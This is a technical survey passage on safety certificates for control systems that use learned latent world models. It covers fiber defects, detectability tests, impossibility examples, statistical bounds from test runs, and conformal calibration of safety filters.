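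The shift makes the inequality stricter, so the designer has to check it again. In the model, the original barrier could fall at a rate of up to αφ. Now it can fall at a rate of at most α(φ − m), and it must stop falling at φ = m instead of φ = 0. A controller with limited force may be able to hold the old boundary but not the new one.

Suppose L = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and α = 4, and the largest value of φ is 1. The margin for model error is 0.5 × 0.8/4 = 0.1. If D = 0.03, then m = 0.13, and the region where φ is at least 0.13 remains usable. For a cart on a track that extends 2 metres to each side, with φ = 1 − |p|/2 at position p, this region reaches 1.74 metres from the center. The region is guaranteed safe if the shifted barrier passes its check.

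If D = 0.95, then m = 1.05, which is more than φ can reach. The shifted barrier is then at most −0.05 everywhere, so its inequality would require φ to keep rising at a rate of at least 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. φ cannot rise at its maximum, so no usable region is left. Even with a perfect world model (γ = 0), m would be 0.95, and the guaranteed region would extend only 10 centimetres from the center of the track.

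### Learned encoders for a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins for learned encoders that compress the four numbers that describe a cart and pole into two. The safety constraint requires the cart to stay on a track like the one above. They trained 30 encoders of each of two variants, with matched random seeds, on the same 40 recordings of an expert controller. The plain variant learned to predict how its latent moves and to imitate the expert's pushes. The other had an additional loss, called a safety readout, for recovering the cart's position from the latent.

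| | Plain | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the recovered cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average estimated model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders that kept the cart on the track | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Encoders with a usable region left (α = 4) | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The two variants imitated the expert equally well. Their ranges of model error overlapped, with a slightly higher average for the encoders with the readout, but their ranges of defects did not overlap. In the plain encoders, a state near the center of the track could have nearly the same latent as one about 1.5 metres away.

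Fifty-nine of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in every test run, so the tests alone were no basis for preferring one variant. The exception was a plain encoder. In its failed run, the cart reached the edge of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26. Mootz and colleagues excluded this encoder from their count of usable regions.

The result of 0 out of 29 depends partly on a cautious calculation. The team first lowered each barrier until it didn't overstate safety at any recorded state, then subtracted the estimated defect. The first step already covers the variation among recorded states, so the calculation counts some of the loss twice. They kept the full defect because the recordings don't show how much safety varies among unvisited states. The barrier inequality also failed at recorded states for 14 of the 29 plain encoders, so the theorem doesn't apply to those 14 anyway.

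The choice of α matters too, because a larger value reduces the margin for model error. Only 3 of the 30 encoders with the readout had a usable region at α = 1, but all 30 did at α = 8. None of the plain encoders had one at any setting.

None of these regions is certified. The team estimated γ from samples, and estimated D by comparing recorded states with similar latents and by searching along fibers for less safe states. The search can miss parts of a fiber or include states that the system never reaches. The team presents the estimates as a way to diagnose an encoder. This diagnosis requires the true state, which the encoders received as input but a system trained only on images would not have.

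### What other methods need to know

Other ways to carry a proof over to the real system also depend on knowledge of the true state but use it differently. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) estimates the state from a camera image and allows for the error in that estimate. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) encodes a whole set of possible states instead of a single estimate. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) adapts a barrier from a simple model to a more complex one. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) divides the latent space into cells and checks every possible path between them.

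| Method | What one must know about the true state |
|---|---|
| Lutkus and colleagues | Which states are unsafe, which latents they map to, and a bound on model error at every relevant state |
| Mootz and colleagues | How much safety varies among the reachable states on each fiber, and the same kind of bound on model error |
| Dean and colleagues | That each sensor reading determines the state, a bound on the error of each estimate, and the equations of motion |
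| Wu and colleagues | An estimate of every state variable with a guaranteed error bound, and a bound on latent model error |
| Bousias and colleagues | The full state during operation, and the equations of both systems |
| Reed and colleagues | The full state in every training transition, the unsafe and goal regions, the states reachable in one step, and a bound on how sharply the dynamics vary |

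### Allowing for an uncertain state estimate

Dean and colleagues consider systems in which the control input u enters linearly, so the rate of change of h is a(x) + b(x)·u. If the true state is within ε of the estimate x̂, it is enough to choose an input that satisfies

$$a(\hat x)+b(\hat x)\cdot u-\varepsilon\big(L_a+L_{\alpha h}+L_b\|u\|\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(\hat x)),$$

where the constants $L_a$, $L_{\alpha h}$ and $L_b$ limit how fast a, α(h) and b change between states. Each term can differ between the estimate and the true state by at most its constant times ε, so the ordinary barrier inequality holds at the true state. A stronger input needs a larger margin, because its effect is uncertain too.

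The states where the controller has the least room for error need the most training examples, because in the paper's error model the estimate at a state improves with the number of examples nearby.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway with an estimator trained on 800 labeled images. Assuming an error of at most 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway within its tilt limits, while an ordinary barrier filter did not. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than assumed, and the team had estimated the constants on a grid, so the run did not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. It is also a strong assumption that a reading determines the state, and the camera images of the wax and the opaque bottle would not satisfy it.

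Wu and colleagues apply similar reasoning in a latent space. They simulate a drone that carries a hanging load through a gate. The encoder compresses 16 state variables into 8, and three linear functions of the latent serve as barriers for vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load. The method starts with a box around the estimated state, allowing for errors of 0.05 in positions and speeds and 0.02 in angles and rotation rates. It then computes a set of latents that is certain to contain the encoding of every state in the box. The set is a zonotope, meaning a center c plus any combination of vectors $g_1,\dots,g_q$ with coefficients between −1 and 1. The lowest value of a linear barrier w·z + b on this set is

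$$w\cdot c+b-\sum_j|w\cdot g_j|.$$

For example, if the vertical barrier is 0.05 at the center and the sum is 0.07, the lowest value is −0.02. A filter that checks only the center would count the situation as safe.

The set-based filter got the drone through the gate in all five test scenarios, while a filter that used only the estimate succeeded in one and a filter with a fixed margin succeeded in two. In 135 of 3,324 barrier checks (4.1 percent), the estimate passed but some point in the set did not. No single margin suited both the vertical and swing barriers. The fixed margin of 0.031 was less than half the average spread of the vertical barrier and about five times that of the swing barrier.

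Five scenarios is a small sample, and the formal guarantee did not carry over to the drone. The latent model's error reached 2.46 in checks near the gate. Once this error is accounted for, the three margins in the theorem are all negative (−2.33, −1.48 and −0.67), so the theorem does not establish safety for any of the barriers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the improvement as empirical.

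The box is also different from a fiber. A better sensor makes the box smaller, but, as Mootz and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the fiber, which depends on the encoder. Two states far apart in the original 16 dimensions can have the same latent state even with a perfect measurement of the drone's position.

### Borrowing a barrier from a simpler model

For Bousias and colleagues, the simple system plays the part of the latent model. A map Π assigns each state x of the complex system to the closest state of the simple one, and a simulation function V measures the remaining mismatch. If $b_1$ is a barrier for the simple system, the transferred barrier is

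$$b_2(x)=b_1(\Pi(x))-m\big(V(\Pi(x),x)\big),$$

where the margin m is zero when there is no mismatch and grows with V. The mismatch must also shrink over time when the simple system copies the complex one through a specified control rule. Bousias and colleagues say that finding a suitable V and control rule by hand can be difficult, and they hope to learn them from data.

Their example transfers a barrier from a point that can accelerate in any direction to a quadrotor. The map Π keeps the drone's position and velocity and drops its tilt and rotation. With their choice of V, the mismatch is zero in every state, so the margin is zero and the transferred barrier is the original one. The simulated drone avoided every obstacle, but the experiment didn't test the margin.

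The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the simple system satisfies the barrier inequality for every input, whereas a barrier function guarantees only that some input does. When an upright drone flies level toward an obstacle at its own height, the point can brake immediately, but the drone's thrust acts straight up, so the drone has to tilt before it can slow down. At the edge of the transferred safe set, no thrust or turning force satisfies the inequality. A complete proof would have to account for how fast the drone can tilt, which Π leaves out.

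### Checking every cell of a latent space

Reed and colleagues allow for merged states by letting a latent have several possible successors. The next latent after z can be the encoding of any state that follows from any state encoded as z. In the four-vehicle example, braking "near" the wall could lead to either a safe stop or a collision, and a proof would have to cover both.

They build a finite map of the latent space in four steps:

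1. They train an encoder with a restricted, convex structure, so that sampling a convex region of states is enough to find a set of latents that contains its whole encoding with high confidence.
2. They divide the latent space into cells. A cell counts as unsafe if it lies in the enlarged encoding of an unsafe region, and as a goal only if no reachable state outside the goal can map to it.
3. They learn the possible successors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error bound along with each prediction. An extra input accounts for the differences between states with the same latent.
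4. They draw an arrow from one cell to another whenever the prediction and its error bound allow the move. A standard algorithm then finds the cells from which every path reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell.

If a cell passes, every real state in the specified domain that maps to it also reaches the goal safely, with at least 99.999 percent confidence in the experiments. This figure covers the sampling of the regions. The error bound on the dynamics separately assumes that the learned model has a suitable form and that there is a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can vary. As with the Lipschitz constants discussed earlier, samples alone cannot establish such a limit.

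The paper's largest example is a simulated robot steered by a neural network, with two position coordinates and 24 distance readings. The encoder compresses these 26 numbers into two. The distance readings depend on the robot's position among fixed obstacles, so the compression is less drastic than those numbers suggest. The method verified about 48 percent of the latent region, and building the map took about an hour and 44 minutes.

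In a smaller example with six state variables, dividing the original space into coarse cells took 51 minutes and proved success only for states already in the goal. The map of the latent space took about 30 minutes and covered the whole region. Adding an obstacle reduced the verified share to 47 percent, partly because some paths that avoid the obstacle in the original space pass through its encoding in the latent space.

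Cells that fail the check are not necessarily dangerous. In the robot example, one cell near an obstacle contains the starting points of both a safe run and an unsafe one, so the method cannot verify that cell.

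## When no latent certificate can exist

A margin can make up for some of what an encoder drops, but for some encoders no finite margin is large enough. Mootz and colleagues prove this in *Latent Safety Filters* with a system that has just two state variables:

$$\dot x_1=c\,x_2+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-a\,x_2+b\,x_1.$$

Here u is the control input, and a, b and c are constants. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, so the latent is z = $x_1$. The safety function is h = (1 − $x_1$) − ℓ$x_2$ with ℓ > 0, so a larger $x_2$ makes the system less safe.

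One can read the equations as a crude model of a battery, where $x_1$ is the load and $x_2$ is the temperature relative to room temperature. The load heats the battery, heat escapes at the rate $a x_2$, and a hot battery can't safely carry as much load as a cool one. If $a$ is negative, a warm battery produces heat faster than it loses it, and the temperature keeps rising. The number $c$ measures how strongly the temperature affects the load.

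### Two runs with the same latents

Let c = 0, a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, with a controller that always applies zero input. In both runs the load starts at zero and stays there, so the temperature changes only through thermal runaway. The first battery starts exactly at room temperature and stays there, so h = 1 at all times. The second starts 0.01 warmer, so h = 1 − 0.005eᵗ.

| Time | Latent (both runs) | Input (both runs) | h, first run | h, second run |
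|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.727 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.02 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −13.9 |

The second battery becomes unsafe after about 5.3 time units, and h then falls without limit.

A certificate φ must never overstate the safety of a reachable state. Every state of the second battery has the latent 0, so φ gives them all the same value, φ(0). No certificate can exist, because h eventually falls below any number chosen for φ(0). Even φ(0) = −1,000 overstates the true safety after about 12.2 time units.

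The example also shows that a runtime monitor using only latents and inputs can't distinguish the safe battery from the unsafe one, because the latent and input histories are the same in both runs. This holds even for a monitor that compares the latent's predicted motion with its actual motion. The latent model ż = u is exact in both runs, so the prediction error is always zero, and with any threshold the monitor would raise an alarm in both runs or in neither.

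The earlier argument about mixed fibers concerned filters that use only the current latent and the proposed action, so it might not apply to a filter with memory. But memory would not help a filter distinguish the batteries, because their pasts also look the same.

The function 1 − z meets the conditions for a barrier function for the latent model. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Lutkus and colleagues, which requires the certified latents to lie inside the induced safe set. A hot enough battery is unsafe at any load, so every fiber contains an unsafe state and the induced safe set is empty.

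### Changing one condition at a time

Mootz and colleagues list three properties of the dropped variable: it can never be inferred from the latent, it is unstable, and true safety has no lower limit on the reachable part of a fiber. The third property alone rules out a certificate. Instability explains how safety can have no lower limit even when the set of starting points is bounded, and monitors fail because the variable can't be inferred from the latent.

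Suppose first that c is not zero, so the temperature leaks into the latent through its effect on the load. Rearranging the first equation gives

$$x_2=\frac{\dot z-u}{c}.$$

A filter that measures how fast the latent changes can then compute the temperature and account for it. Control engineers call an algorithm that reconstructs hidden variables this way an observer. The current latent still does not contain the temperature, so the leak helps only a filter that also uses the latent's recent history.

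A weak leak may be useless in practice, because the formula divides measurement errors by c. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.005 in ż becomes an error of 0.5 in the temperature, and a battery with almost no load becomes unsafe at a temperature of 2. A monitor based on ż = u would register a prediction error of only about 0.02 at that temperature. If errors of 0.05 are normal for the model, the monitor would give no useful warning.

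Now suppose a is positive, so the hidden variable decays. Heat then escapes faster than the battery produces it, and the temperature stays bounded as long as the load does. The worst-case temperature on each fiber is therefore finite, so a finite margin can cover it.

For the last change, Mootz and colleagues replace ℓ$x_2$ in the safety function with ℓ·tanh($x_2$), so the effect on safety levels off at ℓ as $x_2$ grows. This makes φ(z) = 1 − z − ℓ a lower bound on the safety function. With ℓ = 0.5, a filter that keeps the load at or below 0.5 keeps the battery safe at any temperature. The temperature is still unstable and a monitor still can't detect it, but the filter no longer needs its value. However, the filter limits the battery to half the load it could carry when cool.

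### Detectability

Detectability makes hidden information manageable. In *Input-Output-to-State Stability*, Krichman, Sontag and Wang call a linear system detectable if any two trajectories that produce the same output approach each other. Here, the output is the latent, and both trajectories receive the same inputs.

A cup of coffee in a closed room is a simple example of a detectable system. Someone who knows only the room's temperature can't tell how hot the coffee was when it was poured, but after a few hours it will be at room temperature regardless. The overheating battery is not detectable, because the temperatures of two batteries with the same load history can keep diverging. Observability is a stronger property than detectability, because it requires the output history to determine the state exactly.

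For nonlinear systems, Krichman and colleagues require the state's size to stay within a bound that combines a fading effect of the starting point with the largest inputs and outputs so far. They prove that a system has this property exactly when one can build an estimator that eventually gives an upper limit on the state's size. An upper limit can also be enough for safety. A filter given an upper limit of 1 on the battery's temperature can set a safe load without the exact value.

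Toso and colleagues consider discrete-time linear systems that a controller could stabilize from the raw observations. They show that a controller that receives only the latents, even one with memory, can stabilize such a system if and only if the system is detectable from the latents, meaning that every mode that does not die out by itself affects them.

Safety requires less than detectability of the full state, because a mode can grow unobserved without harm if the constraint doesn't depend on it. Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger (2023), in *Nonlinear Functional Estimation*, study a weaker property, functional detectability, which concerns one quantity of interest instead of the full state. In a linear system, it requires each mode to be stable, observable or irrelevant to that quantity. They extend the idea to nonlinear systems and prove that a stable estimator of the quantity exists if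 and only if the system has this property. In their example, they estimate the total load of a power system whose full state is not detectable.

Mootz and colleagues apply the same idea with true safety as the quantity of interest, and call the result safety-detectability.

### When the hidden part settles down

For nonlinear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove a lemma that keeps the fiber defect finite. Write the state as (z, v), where v contains everything the encoder drops. The lemma has three assumptions:

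1. The hidden part v starts within a distance $V_0$ of zero, and h changes along a fiber at a rate of at most $L_V$.
2. Any two values of v with the same latent and input approach each other at a relative rate of at least a, where a is positive.
3. When v is zero, the latent and the input push it away from zero at a speed of at most κ.

The size of v then grows at a rate of at most κ − a‖v‖, which is negative once ‖v‖ exceeds κ/a. So v can never be larger than $V_0$ + κ/a. Two states on the same fiber are at most twice that distance apart, which gives

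$$D\ \le\ 2L_V\Big(V_0+\frac{\kappa}{a}\Big).$$

The lemma assumes that the state separates into z and v over the whole region of interest. A linear encoder allows this, but a general learned encoder may allow it only locally, because its fibers can be disconnected.

A finite bound can still be too large to use. Suppose the battery has a constant load of 0.5 and a starting temperature between −0.5 and 0.8, with a = 0.8, b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The lemma gives a bound of 2 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) = 1.425, but the true defect, measured from a battery at room temperature, is only 0.4. The latent barrier 1 − z is 0.5 at this load. Subtracting the true defect leaves a margin of 0.1, but subtracting the lemma's bound gives −0.925.

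The limit κ has to cover whatever inputs the filter applies. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier filter can enforce its constraint and still make other parts of the state grow without bound, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter. An engineer who measures those parts can notice the growth. In the battery counterexample, by contrast, the failure occurs without any input and never appears in the latent.

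Mootz and colleagues then vary only a in this example. The load stays at 0.5, so the latent barrier is 0.5 in every run. For positive a, the temperature approaches 0.5/a, and the worst temperature is either this value or the highest starting temperature, 0.8.

| a | Temperature approached | Latent barrier | Worst true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
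| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | no lower limit |

Worst-case safety crosses zero at a = 0.5, where the hidden temperature is still stable. For a between 0 and 0.5, a certificate exists, but it must be negative at this load because some batteries will overheat. Detectability therefore makes the necessary margin finite but does not guarantee that anything is left after subtracting it. At a = 0, the temperature does not grow by itself, but the constant load heats the battery forever, so no certificate exists.

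### A test for linear systems

For most linear systems, Mootz and colleagues can say exactly which encoders admit a certificate. Suppose ẋ = Ax + Bu and z = Cx, with a safety function whose slopes in the state variables form the vector w. The test has three steps:

1. Find every direction d for which Cd, CAd, CA²d and all further products are zero. Moving the state in such a direction never changes the latent, now or later.
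2. Among these hidden directions, find the ones along which a displacement grows by itself. In the simplest case these are eigenvectors of A with a positive eigenvalue.
3. Check that w·d = 0 for each of the growing directions, so that safety doesn't depend on them.

If eigenvalues repeat, the ordinary eigenvectors may not supply all the growing directions. *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026) covers this case by defining functional detectability with generalized eigenvectors.

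As an example, take three state variables and an encoder that keeps only the first:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\ 1&0&1\\ 0&2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

CA is (−1, 0, 0) and CA² is (1, 0, 0), so $x_2$ and $x_3$ never affect the latent. Multiplying (0, 1, 1) by A leaves it unchanged, so a displacement in this direction grows. Multiplying (0, 1, −2) by A scales it by −2, so a displacement in this direction dies out. Only the growing direction matters for the test, and w·(0, 1, 1) is the sum of the last two entries of w.

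| Safety function | w | w·(0, 1, 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − $x_1$ | (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | passes |
| 1 − $x_1$ − $x_2$ | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | fails |
| 1 − $x_1$ − $x_2$ + $x_3$ | (−1, −1, 1) | 0 | passes |

The encoder admits a certificate for the last safety function, even though that function includes both hidden variables, each of which can grow without limit. The function depends only on their difference, y = $x_2$ − $x_3$. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives ẏ = $x_1$ − 2y, so y stays bounded as long as $x_1$ does. The same encoder admits no certificate for the constraint in the second row.

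The theorem behind the test assumes that the starting states are bounded, the visible part of the state stays bounded, and the controller responds to the latent without sudden jumps. It also excludes hidden modes on the border between growing and dying out. If the safety function passes the test, the fiber defect is finite, and any barrier that meets the transfer bound's conditions carries over with a finite margin. If it fails, no continuous certificate exists, as long as the possible starting states include a small ball around a state whose safety does not rise without limit.

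The proof of the negative half generalizes the two batteries. Take the run from the center of that ball, and move its starting point slightly in both directions along a hidden direction d that affects safety and grows. All three runs have the same latents and inputs, so the displacement grows undisturbed. At time t, one of the two neighbors is less safe than the middle run by

$$\varepsilon\,\big|w^{\top}e^{At}d\big|,$$

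where ε is the size of the initial step. This quantity grows beyond any limit, and a certificate would have to stay below the safety of the worse neighbor. Giving the controller a memory of past latents changes nothing, because the neighbors share those too.

The condition on rising safety excludes a case in which the batteries stay safe even though the temperature is hidden and unstable. If b = 1 and a controller could hold the battery's load at −2 from the start, both batteries would get colder forever and remain safe. The equations allow a load of −2, although it is meaningless for a real battery.

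The test gives a yes-or-no answer, and even a tiny effect of the hidden variables on the latent is enough to change it. If C were (1, 0.000001, 0) in the example, every direction would affect the latent and all three safety functions would pass. But an observer would then have to recover the hidden variables from a signal a million times smaller than they are, and ordinary sensor noise would mask that signal. Mootz and colleagues leave open how long the recovery takes and how sensitive it is to noise as the effect shrinks.

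### A cart that rolls off its track

The same failure appears in the standard model of a cart that balances a pole. Mootz and colleagues consider an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. The cart has to stay within 2 metres of the center of its track. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on its angle, its angular speed and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed. The latent therefore contains everything needed to predict the pole's motion and keep it upright.

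In two simulated runs, the pole starts at rest with a tilt of 0.1 radians. One cart starts at rest in the centre of the track, and the other starts 1.5 metres from the centre, rolling outward at 0.5 metres per second. The two runs have the same latents and forces throughout, but the first cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds and the second leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

A better controller could not keep both carts on the track if it used only these latents. It would apply the same force in both runs, so their positions would always differ by 1.5 + 0.5t metres. After 5 seconds that difference exceeds the track's 4-metre length, so at least one cart must have left the track.

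The linear theorem does not cover this case, since a rolling cart neither speeds up nor slows down by itself. Mootz and colleagues instead examine the fiber of an upright, motionless pole. A cart already rolling stays on this fiber with no force applied and travels arbitrarily far, so no certificate exists.

Robots that navigate with a camera and motion sensors have a similar limitation. According to *Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2021), these sensors generally determine the whole navigation state except the robot's global position and its heading about the vertical axis, so estimates of both drift. This drift matters little if the robot only has to avoid a wall it can see. But if the forbidden area is defined only by map coordinates, the robot has the same problem as the cart, whose latent does not show where the track ends. *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent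 Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2025) studies how estimators acquire spurious information about these quantities, which can make an estimate look more certain than the measurements justify.

A robot's motion can affect what its sensors reveal. For example, they cannot determine the scale of the motion under constant acceleration. In a linear system, two states that are distinguishable under one input are distinguishable under every input, but this does not always hold in nonlinear systems. Mootz and colleagues therefore define hidden information relative to a fixed controller, so an engineer who changes the controller has to repeat the analysis.

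### What carries over to image-based systems

The theorems assume a static, smooth encoder, meaning a fixed function of the current state with continuous slopes. The linear test also requires the matrices A and C. Most systems in earlier sections have neither known equations nor such a simple encoder. Mootz and colleagues say they have no results yet for recurrent encoders, whose latents accumulate a history, or discrete ones, whose latents come from a finite list.

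The argument about monitors applies more widely because it requires only two runs with the same latents and inputs, regardless of how the encoder produced the latents. An estimation gap can produce such a pair even with a recurrent encoder, but we lack a way to find out whether such pairs exist for these encoders.

The linear test needs a model of the full system, including the part that the encoder drops. The learned world model is not enough because it describes only how the latent moves. For the battery, it would be ż = u, which does not include the temperature.

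Learned encoders also rarely hide anything completely. In the maze experiment, the planner latent still changed slightly when the block moved, so the block's position was not hidden in the theorem's exact sense. But the change was too small to be useful. Mootz and colleagues report that the danger scores for the two scenes in a pair differed by at most 0.00016. The failure of one method also does not prove that the information is gone, as Toso and colleagues showed with the two controllers in their cart experiment.

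In many image-based tasks, safety is a yes-or-no label, so the safety function h is bounded below. If h is 1 for safe states and −1 for unsafe ones, the constant function φ = −1 is a valid certificate for any encoder, but it is useless because it never identifies a latent as safe. For these tasks, the practical equivalent of the impossibility result is an encoder with an unsafe state on every reachable fiber. Every certificate is then negative at every reachable latent, and a filter based on one would have to reject every action. Waiting may not help either, since a hidden obstacle can stay in place, whereas a hot battery cools over time.

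A recurrent encoder could use weak leaks by combining many images, much as an observer does. But its memory can retain information after the world has changed, which Wang and colleagues call a stale-memory error. They found little direct research on how stale memory and compression loss affect the safety of world models.

A discrete encoder also rounds away weak leaks. In the battery with c = 0.01, the load has shifted by only about 0.02 when the temperature becomes unsafe. If the latent records the load in steps of 0.1, it may not change until after the failure.

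## What safe behavior in tests can and cannot establish

A single failed run, such as one in which the robot spills the rice, refutes the claim that a system never violates a constraint. Successful runs cannot prove the claim unless they cover every starting condition, because the next run may start from one that nobody tried. An engineer could test every starting condition of a small deterministic system, but not of a robot with a camera. Successful runs can still give an upper bound on how often the system is likely to fail.

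### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system fails in any one run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a tester who sees one can reject every p for which this chance is below 5 percent. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

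The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003%, or 3 in a million |

At this highest rate, the system has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in the next n runs. So 300 clean runs do not rule out a system that will very probably fail within the next 300. A million one-minute runs would take almost two years without a break.

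*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) extends the calculation to tests with some failures. After k failures in N runs, it describes the unknown probability of a safe run by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With k = 0, this gives the bound above. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.99 percent to about 1.6 percent.

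### What counts as a trial

The bound requires independent trials from the deployment distribution. Starting positions, objects, lighting and people must therefore occur as often in the test as they will in use. Twenty runs of a thousand camera frames each count as 20 trials, because frames from the same run resemble one another. Mootz and colleagues therefore took only one hazard from each of 598 episodes when they calibrated their maze filters.

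The system must also stay fixed, and it must not have been chosen for its results on the same trials. Suppose a team trains 15 versions of a filter, each with a true failure rate of 13.9 percent, and tests each one 20 times. Each version has a 5 percent chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of them shows none is 54 percent. Kim and colleagues saved a version of each wax filter every 40,000 training steps, up to 600,000, and reported results for the best one. Reporting the best version is sound if it was chosen using separate trials. Mootz and colleagues fixed all models and settings before generating their last 1,000 episodes, which were for calibration and testing.

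### Averages hide individual episodes

Many benchmarks, including the one Koirala and colleagues used for LSPC, report an average cost instead of the number of failures. For example, the cost might be the number of steps a car spends in a forbidden zone, with a limit of 10.

| Car | Costs of ten episodes | Average | Episodes with a violation | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 in every episode | 9 | 10 | 9 |
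| B | 0 in nine episodes, 90 in one | 9 | 1 | 90 |

Both cars meet the limit on average. If no episode may have a cost above 10, only A complies in this test. If the rule is to stay out of the zone, A breaks it in every episode and B breaks it in one.

If costs cannot be negative, a limit on the true average cost also limits how often high-cost episodes occur, but a test gives only a sample average. Even if twenty test episodes all have zero cost, the true failure rate could still be 13.9 percent. If a failure can have a cost of 1,000, the true average cost could then be 139.

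### The conformal guarantee

Conformal calibration sets a filter's threshold from the danger scores of n held-out unsafe actions. For a permitted miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

Take nine unsafe actions with the scores

0.08, 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.78, 0.85, 0.93

and let δ be 0.2. Then k = 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the threshold is 0.31. A tenth unsafe action gets through only if it scores below 0.31, which makes it one of the two lowest of the ten. If the ten cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so this happens with probability 2/10.

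A poor filter gets the same guarantee as a good one but refuses more often, as the camera-only pouring filter did. Low miss rates also need a lot of data, because k must be at least 1. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 2 percent takes 49 unsafe cases, and guaranteeing one in a million takes 999,999. Each case is a real or simulated failure.

Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills and δ = 0.12 for their pouring robot, so the threshold was the sixth smallest score. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled 7 times, or 14 percent, while using the calibrated filter. This is consistent with the 12 percent target, which falls within the interval of 6 to 27 percent.

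### What the guarantee averages over

The 12 percent is an average over all the sets of 50 spills that the team might have collected. The threshold from any one set may have a higher or lower true miss rate. If the spills are independent and no two scores are equal, about one set in 20 gives a threshold that misses more than 20 percent of spills. To be 95 percent confident that their own threshold misses at most 12 percent, the team would have to use the second smallest score instead of the sixth smallest, and the robot would refuse more harmless pours.

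The guarantee also averages over kinds of hazard, which is how the maze filter on the planner latent could miss about 2 percent of all hazards but 15 percent of those involving the block. An engineer who knows the kinds in advance can calibrate a separate threshold for each, but needs enough unsafe cases of every kind to do so.

Finally, the limit applies to a single decision, and the chance of a miss grows over repeated decisions. If the miss rate is 2 percent and errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 35 hazardous proposals is about 50 percent.

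### When the controller changes the data

The filter itself can break exchangeability, because a new threshold changes what the robot does and so changes the situations it meets. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated on one policy's data is therefore valid only for that policy.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car near a pedestrian. The car keeps a distance based on how far pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths in earlier runs. If the car then drives faster, pedestrians behave differently, and the old distance may be too small. The paper therefore bounds how much a change in the car's plan can change the pedestrian's path, and adds that amount to the distance. For example, suppose the old distance is 1.5 metres,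 the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.1 metres per second squared, and each change of 1 metre per second squared can move the pedestrian by at most 4 metres. The new distance is then 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

The method needs an initial policy that is already safe enough and a known limit on how sharply pedestrians react. That limit is a Lipschitz constant, which recordings alone cannot establish. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), which verifies filters for robots that interact with people, acknowledges that its conformal guarantees may fail when the interaction shifts the distribution.

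### When a planner searches for the filter's mistakes

A planner can break exchangeability even if its environment stays the same, because it does not choose actions at random. Suppose every short route to the goal is hazardous, and the filter accepts 2 percent of hazardous actions. If the planner tries 300 independent hazardous candidates, the chance that the filter accepts at least one is 99.8 percent. If it does, a planner that looks for the best accepted action will carry out a hazardous one. The 2 percent limit applies to hazards drawn at random, so it is almost no guide to the safety of the action the planner selects.

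Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this kind of selection in latent world models. Their standard planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, and samples again around those, for 30 rounds. The team carried out the current plan after every round. In a task that involves moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. Throughout, the predicted outcome kept getting closer to the goal.

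By the thirtieth round, the planner no longer solved 64 of the 122 problems it had solved at some point. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner stopped solving 14 to 68 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six stopped solving at most 8 percent. These are failures to reach a goal, not safety violations, but a search over a learned safety score can exploit the score's errors in the same way.

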